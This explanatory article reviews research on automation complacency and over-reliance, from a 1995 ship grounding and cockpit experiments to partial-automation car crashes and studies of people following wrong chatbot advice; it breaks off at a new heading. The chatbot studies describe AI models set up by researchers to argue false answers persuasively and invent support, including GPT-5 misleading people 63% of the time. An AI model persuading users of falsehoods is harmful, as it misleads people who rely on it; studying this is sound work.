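# Automation complacency and over-reliance on AI assistance: does it harm the users who depend on it most?

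## What automation complacency, automation bias and over-reliance mean

Automation complacency and over-reliance are terms from human factors, the study of how people work with machines. They describe how people who have an automated aid tend to check it too little and to follow it when it is wrong. Research began with airline pilots and the operators of industrial plants, and now extends to doctors, programmers and people who use chatbots. One accident at sea illustrates most of the terms.

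### The grounding of the Royal Majesty

On 9 June 1995 the cruise ship Royal Majesty left Bermuda for Boston with 1,509 people aboard. About 52 minutes out, the cable to its GPS antenna came loose. The receiver lost its satellite signal and switched to dead reckoning, which estimates position from heading and speed and ignores wind and current. It sounded a one-second series of chirps in a chart room behind the bridge console, and its small screen showed "SOL" and "DR" from then on. The autopilot kept steering by the receiver's positions because the autopilot's makers had not programmed it to read the code that marked them as invalid. Nobody noticed for well over 30 hours. On the evening of 10 June the ship ran onto a shoal about 10 miles east of Nantucket, about 17 miles from where its officers thought it was. The grounding injured nobody and cost about $7 million in damage and lost revenue.

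The US National Transportation Safety Board's accident report, *Grounding of the Panamanian Passenger Ship Royal Majesty* (1997), describes what the officers could have noticed. The ship carried a second, independent position receiver, which showed the correct position at the site of the grounding, but the second officer testified that he did not use it to verify the GPS. The officers plotted the ship's position on a paper chart every hour, as the master required, but they took the coordinates from the GPS, so the chart would always match the GPS display.

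As the ship neared the coast, the chief officer saw a radar target about where he expected the buoy at the entrance to the Boston traffic lanes. He couldn't see it through the glare, but he took it for that buoy because the GPS showed the ship on its track. It was probably another buoy, marking a wreck. The second officer, who relieved him, never saw the next buoy but told the master that he had. He later explained that he had "checked the GPS and was on track". When lookouts reported high red lights to port, and then blue and white water dead ahead, he acknowledged the reports but did not act on them.

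The NTSB named the officers' "overreliance" on the automated bridge as a probable cause, along with the company's failure to train them and the design of the equipment. The officers trusted an alarm to warn them of bad GPS data, but it worked by comparing the GPS position with the autopilot's dead reckoning. Once the GPS was also dead reckoning from the same compass and speed inputs, the two positions could hardly differ, so the alarm stayed off.

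### Complacency and automation bias

The word complacency entered this field through incident reports. A 1976 coding manual for NASA's Aviation Safety Reporting System, which collects accounts of incidents from flight crews and others, defined it as self-satisfaction that may make people less vigilant, resting on an "unjustified assumption of satisfactory system state". In 1981 Earl Wiener, a human-factors researcher, described it as a psychological state with a "low index of suspicion". He had seen how often the word came up in accident analyses, and he proposed that researchers study it properly to find countermeasures. Experiments followed, including a much-cited monitoring study in 1993. Even so, Prinzel (2002) observed in *The Relationship of Self-Efficacy and Complacency in Pilot-Automation Interaction* that researchers still had little agreement on what complacency is or how to measure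 it.

Both early definitions are hard to apply, partly because they describe a state of mind, which an investigator cannot observe after the fact. The investigator may then reason in a circle, inferring complacency from a missed failure and using it to explain the same failure. Later researchers avoided this with three working criteria: a person has the task of monitoring an automated system, the person monitors it less than some standard requires, and performance observably suffers, usually because the person misses a failure or notices it late.

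The Royal Majesty meets all three if the standard is traditional seamanship, which calls for at least two independent sources of position. But the GPS had worked well for three and a half years, and the NTSB thought the officers may have concluded that they no longer needed a second source. Whether that was a lapse or a fair reading of experience depends on the standard, and much of the later disagreement is about where to set it.

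Automation bias involves judgement as well as watching. The psychologists Kathleen Mosier and Linda Skitka used the term for relying on an aid's output instead of searching for and weighing information. In *Automation*, a final report to NASA on their joint research, Skitka divides the resulting mistakes into two kinds. An omission error occurs when people fail to notice a problem because the aid did not detect it. A commission error occurs when they follow the aid's directive without verifying it, or despite other evidence against it. The officers' failure to act on the lost satellite signal was an omission error, since they could hear no alarm warning them of it. The chief officer came closer to a commission error when he identified the buoy from the definite position on the display.

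Automation complacency and automation bias overlap. Parasuraman and Manzey (2010), in *Complacency and bias in human use of automation*, reviewed the experiments and concluded that the two are different manifestations of the same kind of problem, and that attention is central to both. Romeo and Conti (2025), in *Exploring automation bias in human–AI collaboration*, use the terms interchangeably. There is still some reason to distinguish them, because a person can look at every instrument and still give the automated one too much weight, which looking more often would not fix.

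### Over-reliance, offloading and deskilling

Over-reliance is the broader term, and most work on AI now uses it. *The Decision to Verify* (2026), a study of people searching for information with chatbots, defines it in the usual way, as accepting an incorrect AI output, and defines under-reliance as rejecting a correct one. This definition of over-reliance is slightly too wide, because it seems odd to say that someone relied too much when they had no means of doubting the wrong answer they accepted. Over-reliance here therefore means accepting a wrong output when one's own judgement or a feasible check would have done better. Under-reliance means discounting an output when following it would have done better. Parasuraman and Riley drew much the same contrast in 1997, calling the two misuse and disuse, and observed that false alarms are a common cause of disuse.

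Both words refer to what people do, whereas trust is a feeling. A person may trust a system little and still use it because time is short. *Measuring and Mitigating Overreliance to Build Human-Compatible AI* (Ibrahim, Collins and colleagues, 2025) also distinguishes over-reliance, a failure in a particular instance, from overdependence, a lasting habit of handing over tasks that one could do oneself. Either can occur without the other.

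A man keeps his appointments in his phone. Entering a dental appointment so that he does not have to remember it is cognitive offloading, the use of something outside the head to reduce mental work, and there is nothing wrong with it. If he knows that the phone sometimes loses entries but stops checking the coming week's appointments, he is complacent. If an entry vanishes and he misses the dentist because no reminder sounds, he has made an omission error. If the phone reminds him of a three o'clock appointment and he goes at three, although the dentist's letter on his fridge gives two o'clock, he has made a commission error. He has also over-relied on the phone, since he could have read the letter. If he dismisses a correct reminder because he feels sure that the appointment is on Thursday, he under-relies on the phone. If he could once remember a week's appointments but no longer can after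 some years of using the phone, that is deskilling, the loss of an acquired skill through lack of practice. A man who never could has not lost a skill, and the phone may be the reason he gets to the dentist.

### Bainbridge's ironies

The argument that links checking to skill is older than most of these terms. Lisanne Bainbridge, a psychologist at University College London, made it in *Ironies of Automation* (1983), a brief paper about industrial control rooms. The paper starts with a designer who regards the human operator as unreliable and automates everything possible. The operator keeps the tasks the designer could not work out how to automate, chiefly watching the system and taking over when it fails.

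Neither is easy. Laboratory studies of vigilance had found that even highly motivated people cannot keep effective visual attention for more than about half an hour on a source where very little happens. So the plant needs an automatic alarm, and then someone has to notice when the alarm has failed. Making the operator keep a log does not solve this, because "people can write down numbers without noticing what they are". The Royal Majesty's hourly chart positions, taken from a screen that also showed "DR", are a close example.

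Taking over is harder still, because manual skill and quick access to knowledge deteriorate without use. An operator who has only been watching also lacks a current picture of the process. Bainbridge noted that manual operators would come into the control room 15 to 30 minutes early to build one. Yet a takeover is usually needed when something has gone wrong, which is when the operator needs more skill than average. She suspected that the automated plants of her day relied on the skills of former manual operators, which later generations would not have. Her final irony was that the most successful systems, which rarely need a human, may require the greatest investment in training.

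Bainbridge also asked how a human can judge whether a computer's decision is acceptable if an organisation installed the computer because human judgement was not good enough for the task. This question is especially relevant to present-day AI. She was reasoning from control-room studies and general knowledge of skill, and she did not measure the size of any of these effects.

Researchers have since applied these terms, and the concern behind them, to AI. Romeo and Conti found 35 experimental and quantitative studies from 2015 to early 2025, with 19,774 participants in total, in journals ranging from cognitive psychology and human–computer interaction to healthcare. The terms don't fit AI perfectly, because a chatbot's answer may run to several paragraphs and be partly right, whereas a cockpit alarm is right or wrong about one gauge. Ibrahim and colleagues point out that questions of personal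 advice may also have no agreed standard of correctness for judging whether someone is over-reliant.

### Three things that studies measure

Claims that an aid helps or harms its users often rest on different measurements: how people perform when the aid is right, when it is wrong, and after they lose it. An experiment in Skitka's report separates the first two well. In simulated flights, eighty students kept a symbol on a moving target while responding to 100 events on a map and a set of gauges. Half had an automated aid that announced events and recommended a response. They knew that the aid was fallible and that the other instruments were always accurate.

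| Events | With the aid | Without it |
|---|---|---|
| 88 on which the aid was right | 83.03 correct responses | 71.85 correct responses |
| 6 on which the aid gave no alert | 2.44 missed | 0.18 missed |
| 6 on which the aid gave a wrong directive | 3.92 directives followed | no equivalent |
| All 100 | 88.67 correct responses | 83.68 correct responses |

The aid made students much worse on the events in the middle rows but better overall, as the bottom row shows. They handled about 11 more events correctly where the aid was right and about 6 fewer where it was not. If their behaviour on each kind of event stayed the same, the aid would stop improving their overall results once it failed on roughly one event in five. That calculation counts every event equally, which is reasonable for laboratory gauges but much less so for hazards such as the shoal off Nantucket.

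The experiment did not measure how well students perform without the aid after using it, because nobody took it away from the students who had it. The group without the aid shows how well people perform when they have never had one. To find out whether an aid erodes skill, a researcher has to let people use it for some time, remove it, and compare them with similar people who practised without it.

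With AI advice, measuring how often people agree with the machine can also mislead. If an AI answers 90 of 100 yes-or-no questions correctly, a user who accepts those 90 answers and rejects the 10 wrong ones scores 100. A user who accepts the 10 wrong answers and 80 of the right ones also agrees with the AI 90 times, but scores 80. For this reason, *From Trust to Appropriate Reliance* (Raees and Papangelis, 2026) excluded studies that measured only agreement or something similar. Its search began with 729 results and ended with 22 studies.

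The usual remedy is to record a person's own answer before showing the advice. *Biased Minds Meet Biased AI* (2025) sets out the possible outcomes when the two differ. If the person was right and the AI wrong, switching is over-reliance and keeping the first answer is correct self-reliance. If the person was wrong and the AI right, switching is correct reliance on the AI, and keeping the first answer is what most authors call under-reliance. When the two agree, researchers learn nothing about reliance. People also have to think before they see the advice, which someone who goes straight to a chatbot may never do, so the method could make users look more careful than they are in daily life.

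### Who depends most, and what is in dispute

Depending "most" on AI assistance can mean at least three things. It can mean using the tool most, like a radiologist who reads every scan with AI. It can mean being least able to manage without it, like a person with a poor memory who would miss medication without a reminder. Or it can mean being least able to check it, like a patient who asks a chatbot about a drug interaction because they do not know the answer. A novice may fit all three descriptions, but the radiologist may be well able to catch the AI's errors, and the person with the poor memory may only need to look at the pillbox to catch a false reminder. We can learn little about people who never had a skill from evidence that heavy use dulls it. A gain in average performance also does little to protect someone who cannot tell which answers are wrong.

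Researchers disagree about whether AI assistance harms the people who depend on it most. Some argue that people who work with a reliable aid gradually stop checking it and so miss its failures. Some argue that people lose the skills that the aid takes over, which leaves them worse off when they have to work without it. Others see less reason for concern, arguing that aids make up for limits of attention and memory, so the people with the tightest limits have the most to gain. Still others argue that checking little is often a sensible use of time when the aid is seldom wrong, and that many people lose more by ignoring good advice than by following bad advice.

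## The case that people stop checking automated systems

Human-factors researchers were testing whether students, pilots, air traffic controllers and drivers stop checking reliable machines long before AI chatbots existed. Their best-known experiment ran on a personal computer.

### The 1993 experiment

Parasuraman, Molloy and Singh (1993), in *Performance consequences of automation-induced 'complacency'*, had forty people work at a simple flight simulation in four half-hour sessions. In the first of two experiments, each person did three tasks at once. They used a joystick to hold a drifting marker on target, switched pumps on and off to keep fuel tanks at the right level, and watched a set of engine gauges. An automatic routine detected and dealt with malfunctions, so they had to act on the gauges only when it missed one.

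For some people the routine's reliability stayed at 88%, the same as the aid's in Skitka's experiment. For others it stayed at about 56%, and for the rest it alternated between the two levels every ten minutes. People caught 33% of the malfunctions the routine missed when its reliability stayed the same, and 82% when it alternated. The difference appeared after about 20 minutes.

The number of failures does not explain this, because the alternating routine was right about 70% of the time on average, halfway between the two steady ones. But people with the alternating routine had a reason to keep checking after ten minutes of poor performance, while people with a steady routine never saw theirs get worse.

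In the second experiment, people had only the gauges to watch, and they caught nearly every failure whether the routine was steady or not. So the failures were easy enough to see, and people missed them when they also had something else to do, not because of steady performance alone.

No airline would accept a warning system that missed one malfunction in eight. Real systems fail far less often, so users have longer to build trust in them, although each hour of inattention is then less risky. The 82% is also an odd baseline because the people who achieved it were using an unusually erratic machine, which kept them alert. Later experiments used a better comparison, people who watched the gauges without automation.

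### How attention moves away from a reliable machine

The usual explanation starts with a person who has more to do than they can attend to at once. If they neglect a manual task, they soon find out, because the marker drifts or a tank runs low. The automated task mostly continues whether or not anyone watches it. Each time the person checks the gauges and finds everything in order, they trust the automation a little more and wait a little longer before checking again. They spend the time saved on steering and fuel, where it is useful. But checking less also means they see fewer of the automation's mistakes, so they get little evidence that they trust it too much. Eventually the automation misses a malfunction while they are busy with something else.

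None of this requires laziness or self-satisfaction, whatever the word complacency suggests, and some researchers regard such a shift of attention as simply rational.

If people miss automation failures because they stop checking, those who miss one should have been looking less at the raw information. Metzger and Parasuraman (2005), in *Automation in Future Air Traffic Management*, tested this with experienced air traffic controllers. They simulated Free Flight, a proposed system in which controllers would share decisions with pilots, and gave the controllers an aid that warned of conflicts (aircraft on course to come too close to each other). When the aid worked, it improved controllers' performance and reduced their mental workload. In a second experiment, the aid was imperfect, and controllers were better at detecting one particular conflict manually than with the aid. Those who missed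 the conflict had looked at the radar display less often with the aid than when they worked manually.

One conflict is a narrow basis for a conclusion, but these were fully qualified people doing a version of their own job, and the eye movements fit the explanation. The eye movements also suggest a simple remedy, putting the automated display where people are already looking. Duley and colleagues tried this in 1997 by superimposing the engine gauges on the steering task, so that anyone steering had them in view. People still missed failures when the routine was steady. Apparently they could have the gauges in view without taking them in, much as Bainbridge's operators could write down numbers without noticing what they were.

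This result makes the explanation harder to refute. If both looking less and looking without noticing count as evidence for it, almost any missed failure will fit. The explanation still makes one risky prediction, that people should catch the failures once they have nothing else to attend to. The second experiment of 1993 supported that prediction.

The aid itself may also create the competing work. Lundberg, Johansson and colleagues (2014), in *The Use of Conflict Detection Tools in Air Traffic Management*, tried to explain cases from 2011 and 2012 in which aircraft in Swedish airspace came closer together than the rules allow, although an automatic conflict detector was working as designed. They suggest that controllers may have to trade off scanning for conflicts themselves against examining the possible conflicts the tool flags. A controller who spends time checking the tool's alerts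 is hardly complacent in the everyday sense, but may still miss a conflict that the tool did not flag.

### When the machine fails only once

In real work an aid may run for months before it fails. Molloy and Parasuraman came closer to this in 1996 by giving people one automation failure in a 30-minute session. People who did all three flight tasks were worse at noticing that failure than people who watched for engine malfunctions without automation. More of them noticed it when it came in the first ten minutes than in the last ten. People who had only the gauges to watch did equally well early and late. So the effect does not require unrealistically frequent failures, and it also appears in the fairer comparison with manual monitoring.

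In a driving simulator study by De Waard and colleagues (1999), participants rode in a car that controlled its own steering and speed on an automated highway. When another vehicle pulled in ahead and the automation failed to respond, about half of the drivers did not take over. Drivers may be more watchful on a real road, where they could get hurt, but half is a large share for an emergency right in front of them.

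An earlier study, *A Comparison of Detection Efficiency on an Air Traffic Control Monitoring Task* (Thackray and Touchstone, 1989), had found almost no effect. Forty students watched a simulated radar screen for two hours as sixteen aircraft, each labeled with its altitude and speed, moved along two flight paths. The students looked for conflicts, meaning two aircraft at the same altitude on the same path, which required constantly comparing numbers. They also looked for altitudes that had turned into three Xs, which were easy to spot. Half of the students had an aid that announced conflicts. The researchers warned them that it would miss a few, and programmed it to miss two, one about 15 minutes into the session and one near the end.

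Between them, the twenty students with the aid had 40 chances to catch a conflict that it missed, and they caught 35. The students without an aid caught 36 of the same 40. The two groups differed mainly in how quickly they detected the early conflict:

| Average time to detect the conflict | Early in the session | Near the end |
|---|---|---|
| With the aid, which missed it | 28.2 seconds | 26.0 seconds |
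| Without an aid | 14.1 seconds | 23.9 seconds |

Forty chances in each group are enough to rule out anything like the gap of nearly 50 percentage points that Parasuraman and colleagues found four years later, but not a difference of 10 or 15 points.

Thackray and Touchstone suggested that the students had tried hard. They had told the students that backing up the aid was an important part of the task, and students in earlier studies had often seemed to see themselves as controllers handling real traffic. Given the 1993 experiment, a likelier explanation is that these students had only the radar screen to watch. The Xs may also have helped, because they appeared in place of the altitude figures, so even students with the aid had to keep scanning the part of the display where a missed conflict would show.

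The early conflict looks like an example of what researchers call a first-failure effect, a particularly poor response the first time a trusted aid fails. Students with the aid took twice as long as the others to find that conflict, and a few took a very long time. The gap closed later, but mainly because the students without an aid slowed down during the session. Those with the aid were only about two seconds faster at the end than at the beginning. Perhaps the first failure made them more careful and this offset their fatigue, or perhaps the aid had left them less tired. The experiment can't separate these explanations, although both groups reported about the same tiredness afterwards.

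### Pilots and controllers

The evidence suggests that professionals don't reliably avoid complacency any better than students do. The 2010 review *Complacency and bias in human use of automation* concludes that both experts and novices show complacency, and that simple practice does not overcome it. Metzger and Parasuraman's controllers are one example. Another comes from Victor Riley's experiments, which Gawron (2019) describes in *Nothing Can Go Wrong*, a review of the field. Riley's participants sorted characters into letters and numbers while keeping a marker on target, and could hand the sorting to an automatic system. Students' use of the system was low, between 35% and 50% depending on workload, and did not fall after the system failed. In a follow-up with pilots, a third kept using the system throughout the period when it was failing.

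These pilots had chosen to use the system and could have stopped, so their lapse differs from failing to watch a gauge. Still, it suggests that flying experience alone does not make people quick to stop using a failing aid.

Failures to monitor also appear in reports from real flights. According to Gawron's summary, Jones and Endsley analysed 143 incidents from NASA's Aviation Safety Reporting System, dating from January 1986 to May 1992. They classified the ways in which people had lost track of the situation, and failure to monitor was the most common. The most frequent reason for this failure was distraction by another task, and they counted over-reliance on automation as a separate reason.

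Their categories may understate automation's role. According to the attentional explanation, a person with a reliable aid is freer to become absorbed in another task, so one lapse can involve both distraction and over-reliance. Gawron's example of task distraction, the December 1972 Eastern Air Lines crash near Miami that killed about 100 people, could reasonably be classified as either. The crew were busy with a faulty landing-gear light and did not notice that the autopilot was no longer holding their altitude.

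### Partly automated driving

Partial driving automation now puts ordinary drivers in a situation close to the 1993 experiment. The system steers the car and controls its speed, but it cannot recognise every hazard, so the driver has to watch the road and be ready to take over at any moment. The system usually works, and the driver has a phone and a large screen within reach.

The Insurance Institute for Highway Safety, a research organisation funded by US insurers, describes two month-long studies of drivers in *Drivers quickly learn to skirt limits set by partial automation systems*. In one, three groups drove Volvos with a system called Pilot Assist, and all three were more prone to distraction when using it than when driving manually. In two groups, this tendency grew over the month. From the start, the third group was doing something else for more than 30% of the time the system was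 on. The groups had different versions of the software, but the researchers could not say whether that explained the differences.

In the other study, 14 people who had never used partial automation drove a Tesla with Autopilot. They covered more than 19,300 km with the system on and triggered 3,858 attention warnings, according to Malay Mail (2024), or about one every 5 km. They usually responded within about three seconds by nudging the steering wheel. A nudge shows that the driver has a hand free and has noticed the warning, but it is weak evidence that they have looked at the road.

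Adaptive cruise control, which keeps a set distance from the car ahead but leaves the steering to the driver, seems to have a milder effect. In IIHS's *Drivers let their focus slip as they get used to partial automation*, people who drove a Range Rover Evoque were more likely to look at or pick up a phone with cruise control on than when driving manually, and more so as they got used to it. However, they did not text more often, and unlike people using Pilot Assist, they were no more likely to take both hands off the wheel than when driving manually. This roughly fits the attentional explanation, because a driver who still has to steer has less attention to spare.

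Some changes in where drivers look under automation are reasonable. In a simulator study, *The Dynamics of Attention across Automated and Manual Driving Modes* (2026), drivers looked at the speedometer less and at a tablet more under automation than in manual driving. Drivers have less need to check the speedometer when the car controls its own speed. The extra looks at the tablet matter more if they replace looks at the road.

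Some drivers say they stay vigilant. In interviews for *Opportunities and Challenges of Operating Semi-Autonomous Vehicles* (2026), users of Tesla's Full Self-Driving, which the driver must supervise, described using it as work. One, who had experience monitoring aircraft systems, was "always looking for it to make a mistake". Another said that watching both the car and the traffic was like having "almost 2 sets of drivers". These accounts deserve some weight, since an average can hide many careful people. But drivers may misjudge how attentive they are, as a crash in Texas illustrates.

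On the night of 24 February 2024, a Ford Mustang Mach-E was travelling at about 75 mph on an interstate highway in San Antonio with BlueCruise, Ford's hands-free driving system, switched on. It hit a Honda that had stopped in the centre lane and killed the Honda's driver. Neither the Ford's driver nor its automation braked or steered to avoid the crash. The Ford's driver said he was "definitely paying attention to the road", according to notes Ford's representatives made two weeks later.

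NTSB's *Fatal Crashes Between Vehicles Operating in Hands-Free Partial Automation Mode* (2026) reports where the driver was looking, as recorded by a camera in the car. In the last five seconds before the crash, he looked at the centre screen, where he was following directions to a charging station, for 1.4, 1.6 and 1.0 seconds, alternating with glances at the road of 0.4, 0.4 and 0.2 seconds. The car had already warned him twice in the preceding half-minute to look at the road. Over the last 30 seconds, he looked away for 14 to 20 seconds in total. The Honda had been in a clear line of sight for about 12 seconds, and a driver ahead of him had seen it and changed lanes.

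Each brief glance at the road reset the timer on Ford's distraction alert, so the monitoring software classed the driver as attentive until impact. Longer glances might not have prevented the crash, because he had no reason to expect a stopped car on a nearly empty highway. The NTSB cites a laboratory study by Kosovicheva, Wolfe and Wolfe (2022) in which people briefly viewed road scenes. When only 1% of the scenes contained hazards, people missed 57% of them, even though the hazards were sudden and obvious. People who monitor a reliable automated system face the same difficulty, because its failures are also rare.

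### What accident reports can and cannot show

The San Antonio investigation provides about the best evidence of this kind, because investigators had data on the driver's gaze and did not have to infer inattention from the crash. That avoids the circular reasoning that has troubled the idea of complacency since the 1970s. The NTSB attributed his inattention to over-reliance because his glances at the road were very short, he had already received warnings for looking away, and he understood what the system could and could not do. However, people also read navigation screens in cars with no automation, and the investigators could not observe how this man would have driven the same stretch by hand. We can only infer that he would probably have looked at the road for longer, since a driver steering by hand who looks away for five seconds or more at a time soon drifts out of the lane.

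The inference is much weaker for the report's second crash. Eight days later in Philadelphia, another Mach-E with BlueCruise on hit two stopped cars in a work zone at 3:16 a.m. and killed two people. The NTSB again named over-reliance as part of the probable cause. But the driver was driving about 72 mph in a 45 mph zone, and investigators estimated her blood alcohol at 0.14 to 0.19 grams per decilitre, around twice the legal limit of 0.08. She was also probably using her phone. The NTSB could not interview her and did not learn how familiar she was with the system. A driver in that condition could easily have had the same crash in an ordinary car. The automation may have made her more willing to pick up the phone, or it may have kept her in her lane longer than she would have managed alone.

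Accident reports also leave out the people who caught the failure. If a thousand drivers brake for a stopped car that their automation missed, no investigator hears of it. We can therefore learn from a report that a lapse happened and how it unfolded, but not how often people lapse or whether they lapse more with automation than without it.

Crash counts do not fill the gap in the evidence. Since July 2021 US manufacturers have had to report certain crashes involving partial automation to the National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA), the federal regulator. By December 2025 Tesla had reported 2,439, about 85% of the total, and Ford had reported 35. The difference may partly reflect how the cars perform and how much people use the systems, but much of it reflects how manufacturers learn of crashes. Tesla learned of most of its crashes through data the cars sent back. Ford's data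 programmes did not transmit whether an airbag had deployed, and the company heard about the San Antonio crash from an online forum nearly two weeks later.

Comparisons of crash rates are more informative, but so far they don't strongly support either side. Jessica Cicchino of IIHS compared police-reported crashes of BMW and Nissan vehicles in 17 US states from 2013 to 2022, according to the trade magazine Work Truck. Nissan Rogues with partial automation had 62% fewer front-to-rear crashes than Rogues with no crash-avoidance systems. But the apparent benefit was just as large on low-speed roads, where drivers have little use for the system, so IIHS concluded that something else about the cars or their drivers was responsible, possibly better headlights. After allowing for such differences, Cicchino found no reduction in crashes from partial automation.

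The comparison also didn't show the rise in crashes that one might expect if drivers are watching the road less. The automation may make up for some of their inattention by keeping a safe distance and staying in lane. Drivers may also choose to look away on quiet stretches of road. If so, the lapses that IIHS recorded are real but mostly harmless, though they could lead to a crash when a car has stopped in the centre lane.

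Cicchino could not tell whether the automation was on at the time of any crash, which is the main obstacle to settling the question. US law does not require cars to record this. NHTSA had planned to propose extending its crash recorder rules to partial automation, but the proposal disappeared from its agenda in 2025. In March 2026 the NTSB recommended that NHTSA require such recording in all new cars with partial automation.

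## The case that people follow AI advice when it is wrong

When a chatbot is wrong, the user's typical mistake is a commission error, which means acting on the wrong answer, because a chatbot nearly always gives an answer when asked. A cockpit warning system, by contrast, is silent most of the time, so its most dangerous failure is not sounding an alert when one is needed. Chatbot users can also make omission errors, as when a doctor overlooks a disease that the chatbot left off its list, but most experiments on AI advice measure whether people adopt a wrong answer that the AI gives them.

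An AI's wrong answer should in one respect be easier to catch than an omission, because the user knows where to look. In *Effects of machine learning errors on human decision-making*, Matzen, Gastelum and colleagues (2024) had people search cluttered images for a letter T, with help from a simulated AI that drew a box around any T it detected. People did much better when the AI boxed the wrong letter than when it missed a T and drew no box. But a box takes a second to inspect, while a chatbot's answer may be several paragraphs of confident prose with supporting reasons, and readers may take good writing as a sign of a good answer.

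The *International AI Safety Report 2026* says that people follow wrong advice from automated systems because they overlook signs of error or because they think the system's judgement is better than their own. Fluent prose could plausibly make both more likely, but *Augmentation or erosion?*, a 2026 review of AI in clinical reasoning, notes that none of the studies it identified had tested this directly.

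### What a conversation adds

Jones, Wong and colleagues (2026), in *Do People Trust AI Assistants Even When They Are Consistently Wrong?*, came close to such a test. In one of their experiments, 420 psychology students answered 30 two-option questions about science, logic and probability, and then reconsidered five of them with AI advice. The last of the five was the question that the student had answered correctly with the most confidence, and the advice on it was always wrong. About half of the students discussed the question with a chatbot, while the rest saw a single line stating that the wrong answer was correct. After receiving the advice, 42% of the students who used the chatbot chose the wrong answer, compared with 17% of those who saw only the line.

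A conversation differs from a single line in its arguments as well as its fluency. The researchers had also instructed this chatbot to be as persuasive as possible and allowed it to make things up. A chatbot that is merely mistaken may be less convincing.

Conversation with the chatbot made students easier to mislead, but it also gave them arguments to judge, which helped them recognise some of the bad advice. On the earlier questions, students who got no feedback switched to the chatbot's answer 81% of the time when it was right and 48% of the time when it was wrong. With one-line advice the figures were 25% and 32%, so students switched more often when the advice was wrong.

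In a further experiment, the adviser was either GPT-5 or another participant, each arguing an assigned side. On the last question, GPT-5 talked people into a false answer 63% of the time, compared with 33% for human advisers. GPT-5's messages were about four times as long as the human advisers'.

### Puzzles with a chatbot that was secretly right or wrong

Jones and colleagues' chatbot was arguing a case, but Shaw and Nave (2026), in *Thinking—Fast, Slow, and Artificial*, studied something closer to ordinary use, where people choose whether to ask for help and what to do with the answer. They ran three experiments with 1,372 participants, including a small online replication. Each participant tried to solve seven puzzles from a version of the Cognitive Reflection Test, which is designed so that a tempting wrong answer comes to mind first. In the best-known puzzle of this type, a bat and a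 ball cost $1.10 together and the bat costs $1 more than the ball. Many people say the ball costs 10 cents, but it costs 5.

In the first experiment, 121 people worked alone and 238 had GPT-4o available on the page. Hidden instructions made it give the correct answer to some puzzles and the tempting wrong answer to others, at random, with a short explanation either way. People consulted it on just over half the puzzles. When they did, they followed 92.7% of its correct answers and 79.8% of its wrong ones. The table gives their accuracy on all puzzles, whether or not they opened the chatbot, alongside results from the third experiment.

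| Share of puzzles solved | No AI | AI right | AI wrong |
|---|---|---|---|
| First experiment | 45.8% | 71.0% | 31.5% |
| Third experiment, no incentives or feedback | 42.4% | 68.5% | 30.7% |
| Third experiment, with incentives and feedback | 64.2% | 81.0% | 45.5% |

Access to the chatbot also made people more confident, even though about half of its answers were wrong. Those who had it rated their confidence at 77% on average, compared with 65% for those who worked alone. People who happened to get more wrong answers from it were not significantly less confident.

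The 79.8% overstates how often the chatbot caused a mistake, because its wrong answer was the one that many people reach on their own, and people without AI got more than half of the puzzles wrong. Accuracy fell by about 14 percentage points when the AI was wrong. If the chatbot made no difference to people who left it closed, accuracy fell by about 27 points on the 53% of puzzles for which people opened it. So roughly 27 of every 100 wrong answers that people looked up led them to miss a puzzle they would otherwise have solved. Most of the others who followed a wrong answer would probably have got the puzzle wrong anyway, although many could have found the mistake by checking, since the arithmetic is simple.

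The assumption behind this estimate seems reasonable, because in the second experiment people who opened the chatbot at most once did about as well as people do without it. The same calculation gives a gain of about 46 points when people looked up the chatbot's answer and it was correct, so even a chatbot that was wrong half the time raised average accuracy.

### Time pressure, money and feedback

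Time pressure ought to make over-reliance worse because it leaves people less time to check. In Shaw and Nave's second experiment, some of the 485 participants had 30 seconds for each puzzle and the rest had no limit. The time limit lowered accuracy without AI from 46.9% to 32.6%. Among people who used the chatbot at least twice, it lowered accuracy from 80.0% to 71.3% when the chatbot was right and from 20.4% to 12.1% when it was wrong. Even under the time limit, people with correct advice did far better than people who worked without AI for as long as they liked.

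But people with a time limit followed the AI's wrong answers no more often than people without one (72.3% compared with 74.6%). Shaw and Nave also counted running out of time as a wrong answer, which accounts for some of the fall in accuracy.

In the third experiment, some of the 450 participants earned 20 cents and a chance in a $20 lottery for each correct answer, and learned after each puzzle whether they had got it right. They rejected 42.3% of the wrong AI answers they looked up, against 20.0% in the comparison group. They also followed slightly more of the correct ones, so they were better at telling right answers from wrong ones, not just more suspicious.

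Shaw and Nave reasonably describe this as a reduction in uncritical use of the chatbot. However, in the table, incentives and feedback raised accuracy without AI by about 22 points and accuracy with wrong advice by only 15, so the accuracy lost to wrong advice grew from about 12 points to about 19. The figures for accuracy without AI are rough because each person did only one puzzle that way, but they don't suggest that careful people lost less to wrong advice.

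The experiment combined payment with feedback, so it can't show which of them mattered. Jones and colleagues varied feedback alone. Among students who had conversations with the chatbot and learned the right answer after each one, 67% adopted its final, wrong answer if its four earlier answers had been right, and 21% if they had all been wrong. Students who got no feedback were no warier of a chatbot that had been wrong four times. 48% of them adopted its final answer, compared with 38% if its earlier answers had been right, a difference small enough to be chance.

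Outside the laboratory, people often ask chatbots about things they do not know. Jones and colleagues point out that these people may learn the truth late or never, and that a bad outcome can have many causes besides the advice. Someone who follows a chatbot's poor career advice, for example, may never find out that it was poor.

### Offloading and "cognitive surrender"

Shaw and Nave call the behaviour they observed "cognitive surrender", in which a person adopts the AI's answer with little or no scrutiny, in place of their own reasoning. They contrast it with cognitive offloading. That term usually covers both behaviours, but they restrict it to deliberate delegation by someone who is still thinking about the problem, as when an accountant uses a calculator.

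To distinguish surrender from offloading, the researchers looked at cases where people consulted the chatbot and it was wrong. They counted it as surrender if the person followed the chatbot's answer, and as offloading if the person rejected it and then solved the puzzle. People surrendered in 73.2% of these cases and offloaded in 19.7%. In the remaining 7.1%, they rejected the chatbot's answer but gave another wrong one.

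This measure records people's answers, but the distinction is about how they were thinking. Suppose a woman works on the bat-and-ball puzzle for a minute, concludes that the ball costs 10 cents, then asks the chatbot and gets the same answer. She counts as having surrendered, even though the chatbot only confirmed a mistake she had already made. Shaw and Nave did not record people's answers from before they used the chatbot, so the data can't separate her from someone who copied the answer without reading the question.

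The effect of incentives and feedback is better evidence that some people had not been trying. If people reject twice as many wrong answers when they have a reason to check, some of them could have caught those errors all along. This is not conclusive, because the feedback also taught them that the chatbot was unreliable. Shaw and Nave accept that surrender is not always irrational, since deferring to a statistically better system can be the best policy. People who said they trusted AI more surrendered more often.

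### Doctors and other trained users

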